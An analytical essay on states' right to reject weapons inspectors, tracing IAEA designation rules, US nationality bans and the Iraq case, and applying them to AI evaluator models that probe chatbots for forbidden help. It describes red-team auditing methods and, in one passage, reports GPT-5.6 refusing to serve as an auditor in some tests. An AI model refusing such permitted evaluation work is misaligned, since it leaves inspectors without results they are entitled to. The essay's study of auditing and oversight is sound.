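# The right of inspected states to reject inspectors and AI evaluator models

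## Inspectors, evaluator models and the power to refuse them

International agreements on weapons usually provide for inspection, in which an international body sends officials into a state's factories, laboratories or stores to check whether the state is keeping the agreement. Most of these agreements also let the state refuse particular inspectors. This right protects a state from spies and from officials with a grudge, but states have also used it to remove inspectors because of their expertise.

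An agreement on artificial intelligence would face the same problem in a new form, because AI models would probably do much of the inspecting, and every model comes from a developer in some country.

An inspectorate is the international body that checks whether parties keep an agreement. The inspected party is the state under inspection or, where the agreement reaches private firms, the company that the inspectorate tests on that state's territory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a report on how such checks might work, uses "Verifier" and "Prover" for roughly the same two roles. These terms come from computer security, where the Prover tries to show that it complies but may be lying.

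### What an inspectorate does

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna runs the best-known inspectorate. States that have promised not to build nuclear weapons accept its "safeguards", which are checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In 2024, the agency applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, according to NEI Magazine's *safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. In its October 2022 *Bulletin*, the IAEA counted about 870 safeguards staff from nearly 100 countries, including a core group of about 275 inspectors who regularly visited sites.

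The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines an inspection as a set of activities by which its inspectors verify that nuclear material remains in peaceful use or is otherwise adequately accounted for. Much of this is bookkeeping. Inspectors read a plant's records, compare them with the state's reports, measure the material and put seals on containers. Other parts depend on experience. At a plant that enriches uranium in gas centrifuges, inspectors may enter the centrifuge hall at short notice, look around, take radiation readings and collect samples. Somebody who has walked through many such halls will notice piping that should not be there, which a newcomer may miss.

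The IAEA defines detection probability as the chance that inspectors select a defective item multiplied by the chance that their measurement then shows the defect. If they pick the right drum half of the time, and the instrument detects the fault nine times out of ten, they find the violation in 45 percent of cases (0.5 × 0.9). The opposite error is a false alarm, in which the figures suggest missing material although none is missing. Inspected parties worry mostly about false alarms, while inspectorates worry mostly about violations they fail to detect. The agency generally keeps the probability of a false alarm very low, for example at 1 percent.

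### Designation and consent

An IAEA inspector needs three approvals. The Director General, who heads the agency, appoints the inspector, and the Board of Governors, made up of member states, approves the appointment. The agency then proposes the inspector to each state where he or she would work. Even with the Board's approval, the agency can complete the inspector's designation, the formal clearance to work in a particular state, only if that state agrees.

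An objection is the inspected state's formal refusal of a proposed or already designated inspector. An objection made after designation is called a de-designation, and it removes an inspector who is already at work. Some agreements grant an open-ended right to object, so the state owes no reason, while others allow objections only on listed grounds. Some also have a rule of default acceptance, under which a state consents if it does not object by a deadline.

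States that have accepted inspection by joining an agreement are still asked to consent to individual inspectors, for reasons of sovereignty and immunity. Reading a factory's books and sampling its products is the work of public officials, and a state does not normally let foreign officials do such work on its soil. States must also grant IAEA inspectors the privileges and immunities that their functions require, which limits what a state can do to an inspector whom it catches spying. The remaining remedy is to refuse the person beforehand or send them home. Diplomacy works the same way: a government may decline a proposed ambassador or expel a diplomat without explanation, because it can hardly prosecute one.

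The fears that lead a state to object to an inspector are reasonable. He may pass what he sees to his own government or to a competitor of the plant's owner. He may come from a hostile country and interpret every ambiguity against his hosts. Even an honest inspector will remember what he learned, and confidentiality rules cannot make him forget it.

The inspectorate needs skilled people whom the state did not pick, but the same skill often gives the state a reason to object. The engineer who can spot illicit piping in a centrifuge hall is also the one who could learn most from the legitimate piping. A state can therefore object to the best inspectors in good faith, and a state that is hiding something can object to them and give the same reason. Even a few refusals can weaken an inspection. If a state refuses only ten of 275 inspectors, but those ten are the only enrichment specialists, it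 has in effect chosen who examines its enrichment plant. Critics made much the same complaint when Iran removed experienced inspectors in 2023.

### Four acts of refusal

A headline that a state has "barred inspectors" can refer to any of four acts, some far more damaging than others. Suppose the inspectorate wants to send a chemist, Ms Weber, to an enrichment plant.

The state may object to Ms Weber. The agreement normally permits this, so the objection alone breaks no rule. The inspectorate proposes a colleague, and the inspection goes ahead.

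The state may also accept Ms Weber and then fail to give her a visa, so that she remains designated but cannot travel. Under the usual nuclear safeguards agreements, a state has the right to object to an inspector's designation, but it must grant visas to designated inspectors as quickly as possible. A visa refusal is also harder to identify than an objection, because deliberate stalling by a consulate looks a lot like ordinary slowness.

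If a state refuses access to the plant, it no longer matters whom the inspectorate sends. Nuclear rules allow some restrictions on access, but not outright refusal. A state that believes unusual circumstances require extended limits on access must promptly work out arrangements that still let the IAEA do its job, and the agency's Director General reports each arrangement to its Board. States that have accepted an additional protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the agency wider access, can also ask for "managed access", which protects commercial secrets or information useful to bomb-makers but still lets the agency resolve the question it came to investigate.

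Finally, the state may end all cooperation, including inspections at every site, reports and camera monitoring. The usual safeguards agreement lasts as long as the state belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a state that stops cooperating without leaving the treaty is in open breach. This is the most serious of the four acts and also the most visible, so other governments have a definite act to respond to.

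Rejecting individual inspectors can amount to refusing inspection. A state that objects to every candidate with centrifuge experience still admits inspectors, but none who are competent to do the job.

### An imagined inspection by an evaluator model

An evaluator model is an AI model that an inspectorate uses to test another AI system or to judge the results. Its origin is the country and developer that built it. Inspectorates might use one partly because it can hold thousands of test conversations in the time a person needs for a few. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give another reason, which is trust. Countries may want to evaluate each other's models, for example to make sure that capabilities are advancing slowly, and a thorough evaluation may need repeated experiments with direct access to a model's weights, the numbers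 that encode what it has learned. Few governments would give that access to people who work for a rival. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the parties might jointly build an "evaluations bot" that both trust, if it can be made competent and robust enough.

Suppose an agreement forbids companies from offering any model that will help an anonymous user attack a power grid. A company in country B offers a chat model, and the inspectorate tests it with an evaluator model from a developer in country A.

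The inspectorate's staff give the evaluator the rule and a connection to the company's system. The evaluator writes and sends test prompts, posing in one as a student with an essay to finish and in another as a maintenance engineer locked out of a control panel. It follows up on the answers, pressing where the system seems close to breaking the rule. Afterwards it grades each conversation as a violation, a near miss or a proper refusal. It then drafts a report, and human inspectors decide what to raise with country B.

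Researchers already run audits with these parts. In the tool that *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes, an AI component proposes three candidate probes, each with a rationale, and a human auditor uses, adapts or ignores them in conversation with a shopping assistant. A second component then rates the finished conversation, and the tool can draft the report. *AuditBench* (2026), a study of methods for finding hidden behaviours in models, includes a version with less human involvement. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model under test in 106 starting scenarios, three times each, for up to 15 turns, producing about 318 transcripts per model. Claude Sonnet 4 scored them all, and only the 50 most worrying went to an AI agent that could read Claude Sonnet 4's summaries and call up the transcripts.

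The maker of the evaluator could matter at each step, though not in the same way.

The prompts depend on what the evaluator model is able and willing to ask. Its training determines which languages it handles well and which attacks it can think of. A hostile maker could also train it to avoid a subject, and even a well-meaning maker can cause problems. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) paired auditor models and target models from different developers. In some of the audits, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 refused to act as auditor when it had no background material or only transcripts to work from, leaving results for it only where it had a real codebase. Most likely, its safety training led it to treat the request to write harmful prompts as misuse. An inspectorate that relied on this model alone would have had nothing to report in those cases, because of the developer's policy rather than any choice of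 its own.

If the evaluator runs on its maker's servers during the questioning, a company in country A receives a record of every weakness the evaluator finds in a competitor's product. This espionage risk depends more on where the evaluator runs than on where it was made. An inspectorate could remove most of the risk by running a copy on its own machines. Scher and Thiergart describe a stricter arrangement, a sealed computing environment that runs only code both sides have approved and hides each side's sensitive data from the other. They doubt that existing chips are secure enough to keep out a determined state.

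Bias in an evaluator model would do its harm in grading, where the model might be lenient towards systems like itself or harsh towards a rival developer's. Practical limits also matter. Two of the GPT-5.6 transcripts were too long for MiniMax M2.5, one of the three judges in *Audit tools of the trade*, so it did not score them. A panel of judges from several developers reduces both problems. How much the evaluator's developer influences the report depends on how much the humans read. In the *AuditBench* set-up, about 268 of 318 transcripts were excluded based on one model's scores, and the questioner and the judge both came from Anthropic.

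There is a little evidence on whether an evaluator treats models from its own family differently. When xAI's Grok was the auditor in harmful-compliance tests, the panel rated the realism of its scenarios at 7.55 on average when it tested a DeepSeek model and 7.00 when it tested Grok itself, with 20 runs in each pairing and overlapping margins of error. This is mildly reassuring, but realism is only a precondition for finding violations, and the scores do not show how many Grok would have found in either case.

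Detection probability also applies to evaluator models. In an invented example, an evaluator from country A draws out forbidden help, where it exists, 80 percent of the time, and the grader recognises it 90 percent of the time, so the inspection catches the violation in 72 percent of cases. Country B rejects that evaluator, and the replacement draws out the forbidden help only 30 percent of the time. With the same grader, detection falls to 27 percent, although the inspection looks the same. A substitution test, which checks whether a replacement evaluator finds violations about as well as the rejected one, would expose the difference.

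Each of the four acts has a counterpart for evaluator models. Country B can object to the evaluator. It can accept the evaluator but fail to issue the import licence or network credentials the evaluator needs, which corresponds to refusing an inspector a visa. It can deny any evaluator a connection to the company's system, or it can withdraw from the agreement.

### The question for an AI agreement

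May the inspected party refuse an evaluator model because of its origin? The strongest form of this refusal is an origin veto, which rejects every evaluator model from a given country or developer. An objection to Ms Weber is not closely comparable, because she is one person with one record. A veto on a country's models excludes all of them, including those nobody has built yet, without any finding about a particular model. However, models from one developer share training methods and perhaps faults, so an inspected party may learn more from a model's origin than from a chemist's nationality.

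No international AI inspectorate exists as of early December 2026, so the power to refuse inspectors and evaluator models is for now a question of design. Companies and national bodies do the current testing. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel to assess evidence and a forum for dialogue among governments to build agreement (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). In September 2026 leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). In the same month the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI, but Wu's (2026) account, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, does not mention inspections.

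The most recent push came on 23 November 2026, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres closed a summit in Barbados by asking states to "begin discussions" on a framework that would include independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He wants them to finish it within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

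A shared inspectorate that picks its evaluators without asking the inspected states looks optimistic, given the positions of the United States and France. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that in September President Trump told the Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI, while President Macron wanted every region to be able to scrutinise for itself the AI systems it uses. Two days after the Barbados summit, a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the text would confirm the UN as a place where governments can discuss civilian AI, which falls far short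 of inspection.

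## The IAEA rule on accepting and rejecting inspectors

The IAEA's Board of Governors agreed on a rule for refusing inspectors in 1960 and has made only one large change to it since. The original rule takes up less than a page of the IAEA's *The Agency's Inspectors* (1960).

Under this version the Director General writes to a state with the name, nationality and grade of the inspector he proposes, and certifies the person's qualifications. The state has 30 days to reply. If it accepts, the Director General may designate the inspector. The state may object then or at any later time, without giving a reason, and the Director General must propose somebody else. If the state keeps refusing and the Director General believes this would impede inspections, he may refer the matter to the Board "for its appropriate action".

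### From a guideline to a model agreement

Some members wanted more than a right to refuse inspectors. One proposal would have let the inspected country, and any country that had supplied the nuclear material or equipment, add inspectors of its own choice to the team. The Board postponed the question for a year. *The Agency's Inspectorate* (IAEA, 1961) records that on 29 June 1961 the Board decided that the professional inspection staff would be agency officials, whom the Director General would appoint with the Board's approval. An inspected state could therefore reject inspectors but not add its own. The right to reject was probably the less harmful of the two powers, since an inspector chosen by the state would have heard his colleagues' suspicions as they formed.

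The Board meant the provisions as a guide for negotiators, and they took legal effect only when a state and the agency wrote them into an agreement. The IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968) applied the same principle to its inspection procedures in general. A state's right to refuse inspectors is therefore part of its own agreement with the agency, and the two sides could in principle have agreed to different terms.

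In practice, nearly all inspected states agreed to the same terms. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, obliged every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material, and the IAEA's Board gave the Director General a standard text to negotiate from. That text is *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), which specialists call by its information circular number, INFCIRC/153. By March 2009, 159 states had concluded agreements based on it, according to the first volume of *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010).

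INFCIRC/153 divides the 1960 rule between two paragraphs. Paragraph 9 sets out the principle that the agency must secure the state's consent to each inspector's designation and offer an alternative if the state objects. Paragraph 85 sets out the procedure.

### Designation step by step

Suppose the IAEA wants Ms Weber, the chemist from the earlier example, to work in a state with such an agreement. The Director General sends the state her name, qualifications, nationality, grade and any other relevant details. The state must tell him within 30 days whether it accepts her. If it does, he may add her to the list of inspectors for that state, and the state must then grant her a visa as quickly as possible.

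A state that does not reply breaks its duty to do so, but Ms Weber still cannot start work, because the Director General may designate only people the state has accepted. A government can therefore block her without an open dispute by not replying.

A state may object to an inspector at any time, even after accepting her designation. The agency must normally announce an inspection at least 24 hours in advance at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and at least a week in advance at most others, and the notice must name the inspectors. A state can therefore wait until it sees Ms Weber's name on a notice and object to her then. Paragraph 85 gives the Director General no grounds to refuse a request to withdraw her, sets no notice period, and has no provision that would let her finish work she has begun.

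The model agreement makes an exception for the agency's first weeks in a country. A new agreement begins with the state's initial report of its nuclear material, and the agency has to check this report and the design of the plants before it can trust any later figures. The two sides should designate inspectors for this work within 30 days of the agreement's entry into force. If that looks impossible, the model agreement provides for inspectors "on a temporary basis", so a state cannot hold up the initial inventory merely by delaying the paperwork. The exception does not extend to routine inspections. It also does not specify whether a state may object to a temporary inspector, but the state probably may, since the right to object in paragraph 9 has no exception for temporary staff.

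The state also has milder protections against a prying inspector. It may send officials to accompany her as long as they do not delay her, she may not operate the plant's equipment herself, and the agency must keep what she learns confidential. A state that still objects to her either considers these protections inadequate or has another reason, and under an open-ended right of rejection nobody can make it say which.

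### Repeated refusal

Paragraph 9 contains the only check on a state that repeatedly objects to inspectors. If the Director General refers a "repeated refusal" that "would impede the inspections" to the Board, the Board considers it "with a view to appropriate action".

The Director General decides whether to refer refusals to the Board, and no deadline or number of refusals obliges him to do so. He has reason to hesitate, because he needs the same government's goodwill for visas, access and answers to his questions. Under the 1960 version, he also judged whether the refusals would impede inspections. INFCIRC/153 dropped the phrase "in his opinion", so the Board presumably makes this judgement now. If so, the judgement has moved from an official who knows the inspections to government representatives, some of whom may be friendly to the inspected state.

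The test is vague because it sets no number for "repeated." A state that objects to three inspectors in ten years has refused repeatedly in the ordinary sense but done no harm. Yet a state could reject all eight of the agency's centrifuge specialists in a single letter and arguably have refused only once.

Showing that refusals "would impede" inspections may be even harder, because INFCIRC/153 measures inspection effort in man-days. At a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, the ceiling on routine inspection is normally 30 × √E man-days a year. E is the plant's inventory or annual throughput, whichever is greater, in "effective kilograms", a unit that gives highly enriched uranium more weight. For a plant with 400 effective kilograms, the ceiling is 30 × 20 = 600 man-days. A man-day is a day on which one inspector has access for up to eight hours, whether the inspector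 is a beginner or a veteran. If the state removes the veterans and admits beginners, the agency can still use all 600 man-days, so the state can truthfully say that it has not reduced inspection time.

The Director General would have to argue that the remaining inspectors are less likely to find a violation. This is probably true, but the agency's standard measure of detection probability would not help him much because it does not account for an inspector's experience.

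INFCIRC/153 does not define "appropriate action" either, but two other paragraphs indicate what the Board could do. Under paragraph 18, it can call on a state to take a step that is essential and urgent for verification, which might include accepting an inspector. Under paragraph 19, it can find that the agency cannot verify that the state has not diverted nuclear material, which can lead to a report to the UN Security Council. Before acting under paragraph 19, the Board must consider the assurance that other safeguards provide and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. No set number of refusals triggers either measure.

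The Board seems never to have used the clause to order a state to accept an inspector. For years Iraq had a large say in which inspectors it received, and Iran's removal of experienced inspectors in 2023 has been the hardest test of the clause so far. The clause probably also misses a good deal of pressure that works without any refusal, because a Director General who expects a state to reject certain people can choose not to propose them.

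### Silence as acceptance

The one large change came after the 1991 Gulf War, when it emerged that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly in buildings next to ones that IAEA inspectors were visiting. The agency reviewed the whole safeguards system and divided the possible improvements into those it could make under existing agreements and those that needed new legal authority.

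The second volume of the history, by Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), reproduces the legal analysis. The agency's lawyers thought that existing agreements already covered long-term or multiple-entry visas. INFCIRC/153 allows some unannounced inspections, and an inspector who must apply for a visa before each trip cannot arrive unannounced. Simpler designation, however, needed new authority, probably because paragraph 85 requires a state's acceptance and the agency could not simply start treating silence as acceptance.

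The agency listed simpler designation of inspectors under "optimal use of the present system", alongside measures such as remote monitoring and joint work with national authorities. It seems to have seen the slow exchange of letters mainly as a waste of time and money. There is little sign that it was trying to stop states from abusing the right to object.

Representatives of 61 states negotiated the new text in the Board's Committee 24 between July 1996 and April 1997. Rosenthal and colleagues devote their second volume to the issues that occupied the committee most, including environmental sampling, advance notice and the protection of confidential information. The designation of inspectors has no chapter of its own, which suggests that few governments argued over it.

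The governments did fight over consent when deciding who could amend the new protocol's two annexes, one listing activities that states must declare and the other listing equipment whose export they must report. Egypt, the Czech Republic and Syria wanted each state's approval for any change. Finland proposed default acceptance, in which an amendment would bind a state after 90 days unless the state entered a reservation. The agency's staff replied that technical agreements increasingly allowed changes without every party's consent. The committee went further than Finland and let the Board amend the lists with effect for everyone after four months, but governments kept individual consent for inspectors.

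The Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved on 15 May 1997, contains newer rules on accepting and rejecting inspectors (Article 11) and on visas (Article 12). The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997) prints the protocol in full.

| | INFCIRC/153 (1972) | Model Additional Protocol (1997) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer | 30 days | Three months |
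| If the state is silent | The inspector cannot start work | The inspector counts as designated |
| Objection after designation | At any time | At any time |
| Reasons for an objection | None needed | None needed |
| Visa | "As quickly as possible" | Within one month of a request, for multiple entries, valid for at least a year |

The three months begin seven days after the agency sends its notification by registered mail, so a state cannot extend them by claiming that the letter got lost. The Director General no longer has to choose inspectors for a particular country. He notifies the state whenever the Board approves an official as an inspector, so the whole inspectorate can in time become available there unless the state objects.

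A state could shrink the pool of inspectors under the old rule by leaving letters unanswered, but Article 11 requires it to write a rejection for each person it wants to exclude. Each rejection leaves a dated record. This may matter more than the time the rule saves, because the Director General would need such records if he ever took a case of repeated refusal to the Board.

The longer deadline lets a hostile state cause longer delays. If the agency proposed three inspectors one after another and the state rejected each on the last permitted day, the agency could lose more than nine months, instead of three under the shorter deadline. The agency can largely avoid this by notifying the state of many inspectors at once.

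Default acceptance does not stop a government that is determined to object. Such a government can reject a candidate within the three months, or let the deadline pass and ask for the inspector's withdrawal the next day. The United States keeps the right to withdraw its acceptance of inspectors later "as needed", according to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004), the report on which the US Senate based its approval of the American protocol.

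Where the protocol conflicts with a state's safeguards agreement, the protocol prevails, and otherwise the agreement continues to apply. Nothing in Article 11 conflicts with the IAEA's duty to propose another inspector when a state rejects one, or with the Board's power to act on repeated refusals, so both should remain in force.

The visa rule may do more to counter disguised refusals. Under INFCIRC/153, a consulate that takes four months to issue a visa can claim that it worked as quickly as possible, but under Article 12 it is in breach after one month. A multiple-entry visa also keeps the state from learning about each trip through a visa application. In a 1995 discussion of stronger safeguards, the IAEA had mentioned abolishing visas for inspectors altogether, but the committee did not go that far.

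These rules bind only states that have accepted the protocol. Rosenthal and colleagues list six treaty members without nuclear weapons that had more than one nuclear facility and had not adopted it by March 2009: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico. A state that does not accept the protocol keeps the old rule, under which it can block an inspector by not replying.

### Refusal by nationality

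Governments in good standing also refuse inspectors, and some refuse whole categories of them. The clearest example is the law Congress passed in 2006 to implement the additional protocol in the United States. One section, 22 USC 8162, denies entry for inspections to nationals of any country that the State Department lists as a sponsor of terrorism. The ban covers inspections under both the protocol and the older safeguards agreement. The State Department listed Iran in 1984, so an Iranian inspector cannot examine an American plant, whatever his record or his opinion of his own government.

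The ban fits the IAEA's rule. A state does not have to give a reason for rejecting an inspector, so it may reject one for a bad reason, and it may reject a whole nationality for the same reason. The United States need only send its rejection within three months. If it misses the deadline, the inspector counts as designated under the protocol but American law still bars him, and the United States can resolve the conflict by asking the agency to withdraw his designation. It would have to do the same if the State Department added his country to the list after he was designated.

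This is the nearest thing to an origin veto for human inspectors. It is easy to apply, since nobody has to investigate the individual, and it insults no one personally. Its weakness is that it depends entirely on a list that the inspected state draws up for its own purposes and can lengthen whenever it likes.

The ban does little harm to the IAEA in this case, because the agency has other inspectors to send and little to look for in the United States, which has nuclear weapons legally and accepts inspection voluntarily. According to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, every IAEA inspection there from 1993 until the committee's 2004 report was at the American government's request, to check surplus material from the weapons programme. The same ban in a country under suspicion would be more worrying, particularly if most of the agency's enrichment experts had the excluded nationalities.

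The United States also negotiated a side arrangement to its protocol that lets it, in exceptional cases, give only individual members of an inspection team access to certain parts of a site. The arrangement concerns national security and has no equivalent in the standard protocol, but it shows that a state can limit who sees what without removing anyone from the list.

The drafters of the IAEA rule evidently expected nationality to matter. Since 1960, the agency has had to state each candidate's nationality along with their name and grade. A state that rejected inspectors for not speaking its language would have a weak case. The drafters did not include language among those details, and under the IAEA's 1968 system, a state that keeps its records in a language the Board does not work in must make arrangements so that inspectors can examine them.

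It is difficult to establish from public sources how many states refuse inspectors for such reasons, or how long the refusals delay inspections. This is partly because paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 forbids the agency to publish information it obtains in implementing an agreement, apart from summaries that the states concerned have approved. The Board may receive details, but the public generally learns of a refusal only when the state or the agency makes the dispute public. The known cases are therefore mostly hostile, and exclude routine ones in which a ministry turned down a name and the agency quietly sent someone else.

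### Whether an arbitrator could decide

The 1960 provisions left disputes about inspectors to each agreement's own disputes clause. INFCIRC/153 includes such a clause. If the agency and a state disagree about how to interpret or apply their agreement, they first consult, and the state may ask the Board to consider the question. If that fails, either side can demand arbitration. Each side names one arbitrator, and those two choose a third as chairman. If one side has not named an arbitrator within 30 days, or the two arbitrators have not chosen a chairman within another 30, either side can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to make the appointment. Two of the three arbitrators must agree on any decision, which binds both sides.

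The wording of this clause appears to cover a dispute over an inspector, but the agency would have difficulty framing a claim for the arbitrators. The state's right to object to Ms Weber has no conditions, so using it breaches nothing, and a tribunal could hardly order the state to accept her. The agency would do better to complain about a pattern of rejections. Paragraph 9 first requires the state to take the necessary steps so that inspectors can do their work effectively, and the agency could argue that a state which rejects every enrichment specialist has breached that duty even though each objection was lawful. This seems a respectable argument, but no publicly known award has tested it.

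A state might also want arbitration, for example if the agency failed to withdraw an inspector after an objection, or if the Board demanded that the state accept one. The arbitration clause excludes disputes about a finding under paragraph 19 that the agency cannot verify a state's compliance, and about the measures that follow. It does not expressly exclude a Board decision on repeated refusals. A state could therefore probably take a decision on refusals to arbitration but not a paragraph 19 finding, which gives the Board some reason to move directly to paragraph 19 in a serious case. The Board can also demand urgent action under paragraph 18, even while a dispute procedure is under way.

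Delay also disadvantages the agency here. If the state dragged out both appointments, the tribunal would take at least 60 days to form, and a state under the 30-day procedure could reject two more candidates in that time.

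## Iraq with a veto and without one, 1976 to 1998

Under its ordinary safeguards agreement with the IAEA, Iraq could reject any inspector without giving a reason until the 1991 Gulf War. After the war, the UN Security Council set up a new inspectorate for Iraq alone and gave Iraq no say over its staff. The new inspectorate also had much wider access, so the loss of the veto cannot explain every difference between the two periods.

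### Richter's testimony

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. Israel's government argued that IAEA inspections would not have stopped Iraq from secretly using the reactor to make a bomb. Twelve days later Roger Richter, an American nuclear engineer, told the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee much the same. He had been an inspector in the IAEA section that covered Iraq, and had resigned that week to testify. His testimony appears in the committee's *The Israeli Air Strike* (1981).

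Richter told the senators that an inspector going to Iraq would have to come from the Soviet Union or another Eastern bloc country, because Soviet and Hungarian nationals had carried out every inspection there since 1976. Iraq had recently accepted a Frenchman, who had not yet made the trip. Richter attributed this pattern to the right of states to veto inspectors from any country they chose, which he said they regularly used. He added that an inspector whom Iraq did accept would have to consider how a bad report might affect his own country's relations with Iraq.

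Most of the testimony, however, was about how little any inspector could see. Osirak ran on highly enriched uranium from France. Richter feared that Iraq would place natural uranium in or around the reactor's core, where neutrons would turn some of it into plutonium. Iraq could then extract the plutonium in Italian-supplied "hot cells", shielded rooms for handling radioactive material. Inspectors had no right to enter the hot cells, because Iraq had not declared any nuclear material there. They also could not ask what had become of about 100 tons of yellowcake, a uranium concentrate that Iraq had bought, because full safeguards apply only after further processing.

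The inspection schedule would have made it easier to hide plutonium production. Inspectors came about three times a year and gave Iraq several weeks' notice, and the IAEA had no cameras at the reactor. Iraq could have removed the uranium within days, so the inspectors would have found nothing unusual. Richter estimated that the reactor could make 17 to 24 kilograms of plutonium a year. At the upper figure, Iraq would have gained 8 kilograms between visits, the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

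### The replies to Richter

The hearing record ends with a reply headed "IAEA comments". American officials seem to have written it, since it refers to the IAEA as a separate body and closes by noting that the agency had seen the text. They conceded that a reactor like Osirak could in theory make significant amounts of plutonium, but disputed most of the conclusions Richter drew from this. They said the reactor had never operated and so had made no plutonium, and that Iraq had less enriched uranium than it needed for a bomb. Making plutonium on any scale would have required a steady supply of French fuel, and they did not expect France to deliver more than the research programme needed.

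They also rejected the claim that the agreement allowed only three inspections a year. It allowed up to 50 man-days of inspection a year at each of the two French reactors, some of it unannounced, and the IAEA could inspect further if that was not enough. They admitted that a staff shortage had kept the agency from inspecting as much as it wanted.

Gruemm, the head of the IAEA's safeguards department, answered for the agency in *Safeguards and Tamuz*, which uses Iraq's name for the reactor. He explained that the agency had chosen two or three visits a year because Iraq had only about 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, roughly half of what a bomb would take. The agency planned to inspect every two weeks once France delivered more, and to install cameras later. To make plutonium, Iraq would have had to put 15 to 20 uranium elements into the core and surround it with more. Inspectors could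 have seen these changes by looking into the pool. Gruemm estimated that the reactor could make at most one or two bombs' worth of plutonium a year.

We can't know whether these plans would have worked, because Israel destroyed the reactor before the IAEA could carry them out. Gruemm reported that Iraq had been willing to accept any approach that did not single out its reactor, but a promise made before start-up is weak evidence of what Iraq would have allowed afterwards.

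The American officials answered Richter's point about nationality in a single paragraph, and Gruemm did not discuss it. The officials accepted that inspectors differed in training and experience, but thought collusion with an inspected state extremely unlikely because the inspectors were well motivated and came from a good mix of countries. That describes the agency's inspectors as a whole, so it is a poor answer to Richter's complaint that the inspectors who reached Iraq came from only two countries, both in the same alliance. The officials also wrote that the right to refuse individuals had helped persuade states to accept safeguards, and that the agreements guarded against its excessive use, a protection that consisted of the vague clause on repeated refusal.

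### What nationality explains

If Iraq had accepted Richter himself in 1980, he would have arrived on the same notice, counted the same fuel and compared it with the same declaration as the Soviet and Hungarian inspectors. He would have had no more right than they did to enter the hot cells. The inspectors' nationality therefore explains little of the gap he described, and broader access would have closed most of it even with the same staff.

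In November 1981, the IAEA sent a French and a Soviet inspector to Iraq together, and they found 39 fuel assemblies with about 12.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. According to Gruemm, this fully matched the findings of the June 1980 and January 1981 inspections. The match suggests that the earlier inspectors had counted honestly, but it is not evidence about places that none of them could enter.

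On the same visit, two inspectors spent at most three days each in Iraq, or six man-days. Three such visits a year would come to 18 man-days, against the 100 that the agreement allowed for the two French reactors. The agency left this access unused because it was short of staff and saw no urgent need to go more often, not because of Iraq's veto.

An inspector's nationality could still have affected what he did with his suspicions. Richter said that inspectors had to ignore signs of secret work in neighbouring buildings when filling in the standard report. An inspector from a state friendly to Iraq might have found this easier, and one from a state suspicious of Iraq might have pressed his superiors to ask questions. This is plausible, but Richter gave no example of a Soviet or Hungarian inspector keeping quiet, and he had never been to Iraq.

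Richter's evidence also makes Iraq's role less clear. He told Senator Claiborne Pell that the agency had few Soviet inspectors, because most countries would not admit them, and that most of those few worked in his own section. American inspectors worked mainly in places such as Japan, South Korea and western Europe. Other states' refusals had therefore helped to concentrate Soviet staff in the section that dealt with Iraq, along with India, Pakistan and Israel. Richter did not say how many inspectors Iraq had formally rejected, and the agency may seldom have proposed an American to Iraq.

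The hearing also gave Iraq an argument for its veto, though no senator seems to have noticed. A year before he resigned, Richter had sent the American mission to the IAEA a report on his concerns about Osirak. He was then an international official, and the agency's statute, which the committee's chairman read aloud to him, forbids staff to disclose confidential information they learn in their work. Richter may well have been right to raise the alarm. But from Baghdad's point of view, an American inspector had passed his assessment of an Iraqi reactor to Washington, as a government suspicious of American inspectors would have predicted.

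Events after 1991 confirmed Richter's complaint about access. Gary Milhollin, who ran a research project on the spread of nuclear weapons, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 2000 that a defector had provided the lead to Iraq's huge uranium enrichment programme after the IAEA had come close to clearing the country (*Saddam's Iraq*, 2000). Richter had feared a programme based on plutonium from Osirak, whereas this one relied on enriched uranium. But Iraq had hidden it as he said a state could, by leaving it out of its declarations. The American officials had written in 1981 that inspectors could not reasonably roam a country looking for undeclared work.

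### An inspectorate that Iraq could not refuse

In resolution 687 of April 1991, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and long-range missiles and see that Iraq destroyed them. The IAEA kept the lead on nuclear matters. UNSCOM had a small headquarters in New York and relied on governments to provide experts, many of them on loan. By 1997, 35 states were contributing staff.

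An ordinary safeguards agreement rests on the inspected state's consent, so that state can attach a right of objection to it. With Iraq, the Security Council instead acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it impose obligations on a state without that state's agreement. It required Iraq to cooperate fully, "without conditions or restrictions". A right to choose among inspectors would be a condition, and the Council treated it as one in resolution 1137, which condemned Iraq for turning inspectors away "on the grounds of their nationality" (United Nations, 1997).

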